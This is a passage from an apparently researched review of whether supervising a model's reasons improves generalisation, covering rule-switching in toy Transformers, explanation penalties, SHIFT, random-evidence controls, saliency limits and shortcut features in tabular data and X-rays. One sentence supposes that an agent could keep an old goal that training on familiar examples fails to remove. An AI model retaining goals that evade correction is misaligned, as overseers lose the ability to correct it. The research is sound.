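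Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get a perfect score by following either rule. The unfamiliar strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but in an order that breaks the nesting rule. The table gives examples, along with the results of a cruder rule that accepts any string beginning with an opening parenthesis.

| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
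|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | familiar | valid | valid | valid |
| `((()` | familiar | invalid | invalid | valid |
| `)())` | familiar | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| `())(` | unfamiliar | valid | invalid | valid |
| `))((` | unfamiliar | valid | invalid | invalid |

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the seed and other settings, including weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. All 270 models labeled at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind correctly. On 1,000 unfamiliar strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, roughly as the nesting rule implies, though only three rejected all of them. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either rule. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed shifted the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage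 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that models cluster around distinct rules. The clusters are real but loose, since many of the three-layer models fell between the counting and nesting rules.

### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. An attention head assigns each position in the input a weight, which controls how much information flows from that position. The researchers examined the weights at the marker after the last parenthesis, because these models produce their answer there.

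They looked for heads that distinguish positions where the nesting rule is broken from other positions. In `())(`, for example, the third position breaks the rule because the string has by then closed two parentheses but opened only one. A model that only counts does not need this information. A head qualified if, in at least 80% of the relevant strings, a single cutoff on its weights separated the two kinds of position without error.

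Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Lacking such a head was less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected most of the strings didn't have one.

A developer may not need to look inside a model trained with familiar settings, since the number of layers and the weight decay already reveal a lot. Inspection is more useful when the combination of settings is new. Li and colleagues compared the methods by the chance that each ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models trained with familiar settings, the settings alone scored 0.95 and the attention heads 0.85. For combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the settings scored 0.54 and the heads 0.73, which is better but still far from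 reliable.

The approach also worked on language. Li and colleagues analyzed 79 Transformers that turn English statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, these were the same word. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

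Here, an attention head that gave substantial weight to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences was a sign that the model would follow the main-clause rule on new ones. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the rule, and 85% of the models that followed it had such a head.

### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the rules they predict. They used ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what changes. They made every head in the parentheses models spread its weight evenly over the preceding positions and left everything else intact. If a head's pattern helps a model apply the nesting rule, flattening it should make the model accept more badly nested strings.

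For some models it did. These had heads that consistently gave more weight to positions that break the rule. Other models had heads that favored those positions only if closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise favored positions that respect the rule. All the unfamiliar strings end with equal numbers, so these heads should favor positions that respect the rule. But when the researchers flattened the attention of these models, they rejected *more* badly nested strings. The attention pattern had been suppressing the rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would follow the rule.

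The two types of head predicted nesting about equally well, even though one type worked against it. A feature can predict something without causing it, as yellow fingers can predict lung cancer. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads that worked against nesting may be by-products of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The reversal depends on sorting heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings. On those strings, about a quarter of the heads whose preference depended on the ending switched to favoring rule-breaking positions. When the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings instead, disabling either type tended to weaken nesting. The question-forming models also showed no reversal, because disabling their telltale heads changed almost nothing.

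Ablation on familiar strings could not have revealed any of this. It lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6% on average, and its effects there were only weakly related to its effects on unfamiliar strings. Someone who disabled a component, saw no change and concluded that the model didn't use it could therefore be wrong about a new setting. Premise 3 requires supervision to change what produces the output, and in these models a pattern that looks like the right reason can easily have a different role in producing it.

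### Rules that appear only on unfamiliar input

A third cluster of models presents a harder problem for supervising reasons. Eighteen of the 270 models judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis and rejecting the others. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, where they were right at least 99% of the time. The rule would have been right only about 75% of the time on those strings, because it accepts every valid one but also about half of the invalid ones.

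The models therefore used one method on familiar input and another on unfamiliar input. The star and moon network, by contrast, classified by position in both settings, so someone who discovered its rule during training could have foreseen its failure. For the 18 parentheses models, even a perfect account of how they handled familiar strings would have missed the first-symbol rule, because they handled those strings with a different method that worked. The search for telltale heads would not have helped, because no one-layer model had any, whether it ended up counting or using the first symbol.

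Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training. Checking the first symbol is an easy way to do better than chance, so a model might learn it first and later learn to override it, but only on the kinds of strings it keeps seeing. Two observations support this explanation. First, many one-layer models that ended up counting appeared to go through a first-symbol phase. Second, weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that no longer help, and all 18 models were among the 30 one-layer models trained without it. Every one-layer model trained with it ended up counting.

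An explanation penalty, or any other method that supervises reasons on training examples, could fully correct the reasons a model uses for those examples and still leave an old rule in place for other inputs. For the argument that human-endorsed reasons make behavior generalize well to work, supervision must also change the reasons the model uses in the new setting. The same is true if an agent retains an old goal rather than an old rule.

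Developers could look for such leftovers by saving copies of a model throughout training and comparing how the copies behave on unusual input. In the parentheses experiment, a few unfamiliar strings would have exposed the rule. But the researchers knew which strings to try because they had withheld them from the training data.

### From toy models to large ones

The parentheses models show that a model can score almost perfectly and still switch rules on new input, and that an internal pattern can predict which rule a model will follow while pushing the model away from that rule. They don't show how often either happens in large language models, which train on far more varied data. Li and colleagues could also compare hundreds of models and knew in advance which rules to look for. They expect that in larger models, single attention heads will matter less and random variation will shrink but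 not disappear.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three standards that an explanation of a model's internals must meet before anyone can rely on it to judge the model: it must be possible to prove wrong, other researchers must be able to reproduce it, and it must predict behavior that nobody has yet observed. They rate four common families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Attention analysis meets none. The result from Li and colleagues is a partial exception on prediction, but it comes from tasks built to have clear answers.

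Lee and colleagues show that premise 1 also applies to explanations of models. They imagine a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine article. Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron is active whenever the system chooses the masculine "el". The neuron might represent doctors, which would make the system biased, or it might represent men, which would not. Both readings fit all the training data, so distinguishing them would require a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

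*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, recommends testing explanations in this way. An explanation that describes a real mechanism should still predict behavior after a controlled change that breaks the competing shortcuts.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a search for interpretable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The search used only text, yet the concepts it found also responded to matching images, a very large change of setting. The researchers call this very preliminary. Lee and colleagues cite a less encouraging case, in which an internal feature linked to refusing requests was found using chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

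*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to measure how well such predictions work for models that solve olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions, for instance with different numbers. The organizers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model. One used the model's internal state at the end of the problem and was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points). The other used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned and was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Only the second method was clearly better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

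## Training classifiers to use the evidence people chose

In the parentheses experiment, chance and the network's design determined which rule a model learned. Supporters of supervising reasons want people to choose the rule instead, and according to premise 3, they can. This is easiest to test in classifiers, because researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, mark it as irrelevant and check whether the trained model still uses it.

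### The explanation penalty

Ross and colleagues trained networks to minimize a loss with three terms:

L = −Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

Here n is an example, k a class and d an input, such as a pixel. The first term is the usual classification loss. The label y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives that class, so the term is large when the correct class gets a low probability. The middle term is the explanation penalty. A_nd is 1 if people marked input d as irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or gradient, measures how much the network's log-probabilities would change if that input changed slightly, so the penalty raises the loss when the output is sensitive to an input people marked as irrelevant. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set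 how much each penalty counts.

Ross and colleagues also considered requiring large gradients on relevant inputs, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should often be small when the network is far from changing its answer. They chose to penalize gradients on the marked inputs rather than delete those inputs, since the marks might be imprecise.

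Developers normally pick settings like λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but that works poorly here because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss.

Their best-known test used images of handwritten digits with a small gray square in a randomly chosen corner. In training, the square's brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so the network could identify the digit from the square alone. In testing, the brightness was random. Without the penalty, the network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% in testing. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same level the network reached on ordinary digits.

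Another of their experiments is closer to the situation in premise 1. A network could sort tiny colored images into two classes perfectly using either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Networks learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the networks learned the other rule from the same images and labels. Marking about 5% of the training images was enough, or only 50 images (0.2%) if every training step included some of them.

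Ross and colleagues also tested a method that didn't require human marks. They trained a network, automatically marked the inputs to which it was most sensitive, and trained another network with a penalty for sensitivity to those inputs. On the decoy digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy. An expert would still have to choose between the two networks, but that takes much less work than annotating thousands of images.

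The gray squares covered little of each image. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) used a harder version, in which a color that revealed the class filled one half of the image, chosen at random. In testing, the color matched a wrong digit. Accuracy was 15.1% with ordinary training and 72.5% with the explanation penalty. Adding perturbation training raised it to 96.9%. This method alters the marked pixels during training and trains the network to answer correctly even under the most damaging alteration the method can find within a set range.

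The gains were smaller on real photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions in this collection were photographed with a colored patch, so ordinary networks learn that a patch means no cancer. With the patches marked as irrelevant, the penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. One likely reason is that a network that relies on patches tends to classify any lesion without one as cancerous, so it detects more cancers despite using the wrong evidence. Combining the penalty with perturbation training gave 69.6% accuracy on benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers.

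### Removing features inside a network

People can also remove unwanted evidence after training. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender fit the labels as well as profession did.

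The classifier ran on Pythia-70M, a small language model. To see what it used, Marks and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep those that matter. Here, 67 did.
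2. Have people inspect each feature, by looking at the text that activates it most and the words it makes more likely. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data, to repair any damage.

The test biographies had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The original classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. After the removal, profession accuracy was 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data (93.0%). Accuracy on each classifier's worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% after the removal and to 89.0% after the further training.

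Agreement with gender fell to 54.0% after the removal, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores gender. This is strong evidence for premise 3, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to remove gender and leave profession intact. The researchers' judgments were also about as good as selecting features using the balanced data. When Marks and colleagues used that data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, removing them gave the same overall accuracy as removing the features the researchers had chosen, and lower accuracy in the worst group.

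The method depends on parts that people can understand. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons and gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The autoencoders also miss 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's activity, so inspection would not reveal a shortcut stored in that missing portion.

Later researchers have turned the task into a standard test. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model, or with a probe trained to detect the unwanted signal. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same biographies and includes SHIFT as a baseline. The probe version needs labels for the unwanted signal, so it no longer tests whether people can recognize a bad reason without being told what to look for.

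### The random-evidence control

When a model generalizes better after training on human-marked evidence, the marks may not be the cause. Any added constraint makes it harder for a network to fit its training data closely, and that alone can help. Ross and colleagues noted that penalizing the gradients on every input can improve generalization without any human marks.

A random-evidence control separates the two effects. Researchers train one model with no constraint, one with human-marked evidence and one with evidence marked at random, and then split the gain in accuracy:

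human − none = (random − none) + (human − random)

The first bracket is the benefit of adding any constraint of this kind, and the second is the benefit of using the right evidence. Only the second supports the case for human-endorsed reasons.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control on models that answer questions about pictures, in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can do well without using the picture. Their test set, VQA-CPv2, changes how common each answer is, so these guesses fail.

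Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by making models more sensitive to the image regions people considered important. HINT penalizes a model if it ranks the regions differently from people. SCR penalizes the model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted human importance scores and with random scores.

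| Regions treated as important | HINT, test accuracy (%) | SCR, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Those people chose | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Those people did not choose | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Of HINT's 8.1-point gain, 8.0 points came from adding a constraint and 0.1 from using the right evidence. The differences between using human, inverted and random evidence were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the benefit seems to come from fitting the training data less well. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between about 70% and 76%. On a version of the test in which the common answers stayed the same, both methods made the models worse. Shrestha and colleagues got 48.9% without any evidence by also training the model to score every possible answer zero on 1% of the training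 questions.

Models trained on the human scores were more likely than the others to base a correct answer on a relevant region, but even with HINT, only 30% of correct answers were based on one. The training had slightly changed the reasons behind the models' answers, and accuracy did not depend on that change.

A control of this kind tests a method and a set of marks together, so a null result can also mean that the marks were poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) makes this objection. In one widely used dataset, the usual way of matching human-marked locations to detected objects labels an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only about 2.6 are. Many questions also lack the visual information needed to answer them from the right evidence. If half of the supposedly human evidence is wrong, it will be hard to distinguish from random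 evidence.

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models to match explanations to human marks, to answer correctly when only the important regions were visible, and to be uncertain when only the unimportant ones were. They also penalized sensitivity to unimportant regions. Accuracy on shifted data rose by up to 4.7 points over strong alternatives. The improvement did not appear with random marks, so the method passes the control that Shrestha and colleagues ran. The right evidence can therefore help, though by less than the 8 or 9 points that researchers had credited to it before that control.

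More recent results are mixed. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) tested extra supervision for two-class classifiers, using human marks for the correct class and inverted marks for the other. Compared with standard training on human marks, this raised the score for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651, where guessing scores 0.5, but did not help detect fake irises.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, argue that the quality of the marks matters a great deal. When they tested trained classifiers on images with the unmarked areas blurred, every classifier did better with marks from a network trained for the task than with marks from a general tool for outlining objects. Their full method also beat six others on photographs from unfamiliar settings. But people drew neither set of marks. The network that made the better set learned which regions let the classifier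 recognize the correct class, so it could mark the background if the background revealed the correct class in all the training data.

In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to give consistent explanations for images of the same class from different places. Accuracy on wildlife photographs from camera locations not used in training rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. This supports the idea that relying on stable evidence helps classifiers generalize, but the stability came from comparing images across places, and nobody had to mark or judge which evidence was relevant.

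### What a saliency map can miss

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect a model's output, according to some measure such as the gradient. Even if training has moved the highlights from the background to the object, the model may still use the background, and this can happen in several ways.

A gradient describes only how a network responds to small changes around one input. The gray squares in the decoy digits had ten shades in training, 25 units of brightness apart. A network's output could stay flat around each of the ten shades and rise between them. Its gradient on the square would then be zero for every training image, so the saliency map would be clean and the explanation penalty would be zero, yet the network could still use the square to predict the digit. Heo and colleagues found a similar problem in a small network they trained. Its decision boundary did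 not vary with the shortcut at any training point but curved between them. They also proved, for one family of regression models, that zero gradients at the training points do not stop predictions from changing with the shortcut unless the model is very smooth overall. Forcing a model to be that smooth can weaken its response to the good evidence too.

The size of a gradient can be misleading too, unless it is compared with the gradients on other parts of the image. In the harder decoy task, the explanation penalty shrank the gradients on the digit as well as those on the colored half. The typical gradient on the colored half was 0.0023 for the network trained with the penalty and 6.7 for one trained with a form of perturbation training. But as a fraction of the gradient on the digit, it was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with perturbation training.

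*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks with better saliency maps also generalize better on chest X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in testing, 90% came from the other. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from two directions. The marks for pneumonia were boxes around the affected areas, while the mark for the heart task was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image.

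The table compares ordinary training with four ways of using the marks. Each score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Overlap is the area shared by the saliency map and the marked region, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | Heart: score | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: score | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
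| Unmarked areas scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Same internal activity for scrambled and intact images | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the difference between class scores | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, the method that generalized best had the worst saliency maps. The penalty on class scores improved the maps, but the network did no better than chance. The original explanation penalty, which had worked well on decoy digits, did not help on pneumonia and made the heart classifier worse. But in an artificial task where the shortcut was always planted in the same place, better maps went with better generalization.

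Viviano and colleagues suggest that shortcuts in real images may not be confined to one part of the image. X-rays from two hospitals might differ in contrast everywhere, including inside the marked region, where no penalty applies. Since convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, a filter learned inside the region can also respond to something outside it. The experiments used small datasets and extreme shifts, and the researchers caution against concluding that maps and generalization are never related. When there was no shift, training on scrambled images did worse than ordinary training, scoring 0.50 rather than 0.76 on pneumonia images without the planted correlation.

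A text classifier can appear to use the evidence people chose when examined with one explanation method, but not when examined with another. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with a penalty if a model's explanation differed from the words marked in human annotations. They then examined the models with explanation methods not used in training.

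In one version, the penalty applied to attention in the network's top layer. Agreement with the human-chosen words rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100 when measured by that attention, but barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, when measured by a method that traces each word's contribution through the whole network. Training had changed the top layer, while the earlier layers worked much as before. The network still did slightly better on reviews from other sources. On one set of movie reviews, its score rose from 91.0 to 93.1, averaged over 15 random seeds, partly because fewer runs turned out badly. Someone who looked only at accuracy and top-layer attention would have concluded that better reasons had produced better generalization.

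Ferreira and colleagues then required close agreement with the human-chosen words, using an explanation method that covers all the layers. This time supervision did change the reasons the model used, as premise 3 requires, and agreement measured by the independent method rose to 76.9. But scores fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four collections of reviews from other sources, and by about 3 points on familiar reviews. This result counts against premise 2, at least for the sentiment of reviews and the one model they tested. The words people highlight may be enough to justify a verdict to another person without being all the evidence a classifier needs.

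Ying and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. Predictions were more accurate when explanations both matched human marks and faithfully described the model, but matching the marks did not help when the explanations were unfaithful. They also tested whether measures of "right reasons", such as how little a model reacts to unimportant regions, could predict accuracy on shifted data. None predicted it better than ordinary test accuracy did, so these measures would not have helped a developer choose between models.

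### Whose evidence

All these methods treat the human marks as a single standard. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked 744 people to label short texts and mark the words that supported their choice. The tasks were judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. The annotators formed six equal groups: Black, Latino and white people, each split into under 36 and over 37.

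People who disagree about a label will mark different words, so the researchers compared marks only where all six groups had chosen the same label. The groups' marks still differed systematically. White annotators' marks were the most similar to everyone else's, and young Black annotators' marks were generally the least similar, especially on sentiment. Annotators can also disagree about evidence when values aren't involved. For example, annotators asked where people would stand in a line outside can agree on "bus depot" while one bases the answer on "people standing" and another on "a line outside".

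Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the marks with the words that 16 language models appeared to rely on. On sentiment, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones from the same ethnic group, except for young white annotators on one dataset. The overlap averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models matched no group closely. The gap between groups was small but consistent, with a difference of 0.054 between the best- and worst-matched. Larger models were more accurate, but in most comparisons their evidence matched people's less well. These figures depend on how the study estimated which words a model relied on, and its two methods often give unrelated results.

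A model could thus be equally accurate for every group while using evidence that only some groups would endorse. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues expect such a model to be less robust for the other groups. They did not test this. Doing so would require training a separate model on each group's marks and comparing the models on unfamiliar text from every group.

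## Expert-chosen features under real changes of setting

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a shortcut and then removed or reversed it for the test. Such a test is designed to favor models that ignore the shortcut. A fairer test of premise 2, the claim that human-endorsed evidence stays reliable, uses settings that already differed, such as two states or two hospitals.

### Known causes or every feature

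Nastl and Hardt ran a large test of this kind. They took 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from TableShift, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift. The data are tables in which each row typically describes one person and each column records a feature, such as age or occupation. In each task, they kept one group out of training and tested the models on it as the new setting. The held-out group was people from New England in the income task and people without a high school diploma in the unemployment task.

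Nastl and Hardt sorted the features for each task by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal set also included features that the target may affect in return, and features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. They called a feature anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue the reverse.

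Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, only four counted as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17, including obesity, diet and exercise. These influence the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also leads people to eat better, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. Six features were anti-causal, among them high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely.

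Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the old and the new setting. Models that used the arguably causal features also beat those that used only the causal ones in all 16. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features often did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

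The drop in accuracy between settings was also rarely smaller with causal features, so there was rarely a benefit to weigh against their lower accuracy. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal models achieved this by predicting the more common outcome.

Most surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. Used alone, the anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess on familiar data, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting.

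Nastl and Hardt may have sorted some features wrongly, so they repeated the comparison after removing causal features one at a time, and they also tried 500 random sets of features per task. Using all the features remained best, except in the task of predicting whether students in an online learning program would answer a question correctly. In that task, models did better in the new setting without the feature that records which skill the question tests. They could not explain this exception, and it doesn't support the case for causal features, because that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

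Algorithms that search for causes did no better than the researchers' sorting. They usually found no causes, and one listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Training methods designed to find stable relationships did not improve on ordinary training with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where they could run.

These results are strong evidence against restricting a model to known causes. They are weaker evidence against premise 2, because people also accept effects as good reasons for a prediction, such as high blood pressure as a sign of diabetes. People chose what to record in these tables, so even the full set of features leaves out most of the accidental traces that a photograph or scan contains.

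### When a hidden cause changes

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that real tabular datasets violate the minimax theorem's assumption that the features include every direct cause of the target. Often an unrecorded factor influences both the features and the target, and differs between settings. For food stamps, this factor could be a state's economic policy, which may affect both household income and who receives the benefit.

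An invented example shows how this can cause a model to make errors. Suppose one state is strict about food stamps and another, richer state is generous. The table gives the share of households that receive food stamps, assuming the two states have equal numbers of households with incomes of $20,000.

| Household income | Strict state | Generous state | Both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30% | no households | 30% |
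| $20,000 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| $30,000 | no households | 30% | 30% |

In each state, the share of households receiving food stamps falls by 20 points for every extra $10,000 of income. But a model fitted to the combined data using only income, the one recorded cause, would find no effect of income. A second feature could record whether the household gets a heating subsidy that only generous states pay. The subsidy doesn't cause anyone to receive food stamps, but it indicates the state's policy, so a model that uses it can recover the effect of income. In a new generous state with many $10,000 households, that model could extend the pattern and predict 70%. An expert who kept only causes would remove the subsidy feature, and the model would then predict 30%.

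In a simulation with the same structure, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression and three methods designed to generalize to new settings all got the direction of the effect wrong. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved the predictions.

Their main theorem is less convincing. It concerns mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let φ(X) be the information a model extracts from the features, Ŷ its prediction, Y the target and E the setting. For a hidden factor that affects both the features and the target, the theorem states:

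I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn the relationships specific to each setting, since these raise the first term on the right. But Ŷ depends only on φ(X), so I(Y; Ŷ) always equals I(φ(X); Y) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ). The theorem can therefore hold only if the features are exactly as informative in the combined data as within each setting. In the food stamp example, income is informative within each state but uninformative in the combined data, so the formula fails in the kind of case that motivates it. A feature can still help by revealing a hidden cause, since that doesn't depend on the theorem.

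The evidence that hidden causes explain Nastl and Hardt's results is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in eight of the TableShift datasets and found every kind in each dataset. A changing hidden cause would produce this pattern, but so could other changes. They asked a language model, GPT-4o, for examples of what the hidden causes might be.

### How much experts exclude

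Reddy and colleagues also repeated the comparison of feature sets. The figures below are average accuracies, in percent, over eight datasets: food stamps, income, public health coverage, unemployment, diabetes, high blood pressure, hospital readmission and the online learning program. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The figures also appear in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

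| Features used | XGBoost, old setting | XGBoost, new setting | Neural network, old setting | Neural network, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 69.7 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 81.9 | 73.8 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

With XGBoost, using all features instead of only the causal ones added 7.1 points in the new setting. The arguably causal features contributed 6.8 of those points, and the remaining features, which experts would not call even plausible causes, contributed 0.3. In the neural network, the remaining features raised accuracy by 1.7 points in the old setting but lowered it by about half a point in the new one. Reddy and colleagues also tested three specialized methods, and two did slightly better in the new setting with the arguably causal features than with all features. Premise 2 predicts this pattern, but the differences are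 small, and the researchers chose each method's hyperparameters at random instead of tuning them.

The effect of restricting a model to causal features therefore depends heavily on how strictly experts choose them. For predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, Nastl and Hardt classed 5 of 40 features as causal and 39 as arguably causal. For predicting deaths in hospital, they classed 5 of 7,491 as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. Requiring near-certainty discards most of the useful information, while accepting plausible causes sacrifices little accuracy but hardly improves stability. In 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy dropped about as much between settings with the arguably causal features as with all of them.

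The same cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt cite research finding that smaller classes helped students in Tennessee but helped much less in California. A model could rely on a real cause that everyone endorses and still be wrong about its effect in another state.

### Hospital traces in X-rays

Medical images contain many details that nobody meant to record. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana hospital network. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the others.

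A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. This is the same ranking score used in the earlier X-ray experiments, where guessing gets 0.5. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861.

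Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. But an annotator who marked the token as irrelevant would have removed only part of the shortcut. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions and found that, on average, almost three quarters of the regions were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

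To isolate the effect of the different pneumonia rates, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied the rate at each source while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score on the same two sources | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
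| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on familiar data and the worse they did on the Indiana images. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, but the gap between familiar and new data was statistically significant for every pair of unequal disease rates.

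Despite the shortcut, pooling the data was not a mistake. In the original comparison, the network trained on both sources scored higher in Indiana than networks trained only on Mount Sinai (0.756) or only on NIH (0.725), although the margins of error overlap. The shortcut's clearest effect was to make the network's score on data from familiar hospitals a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

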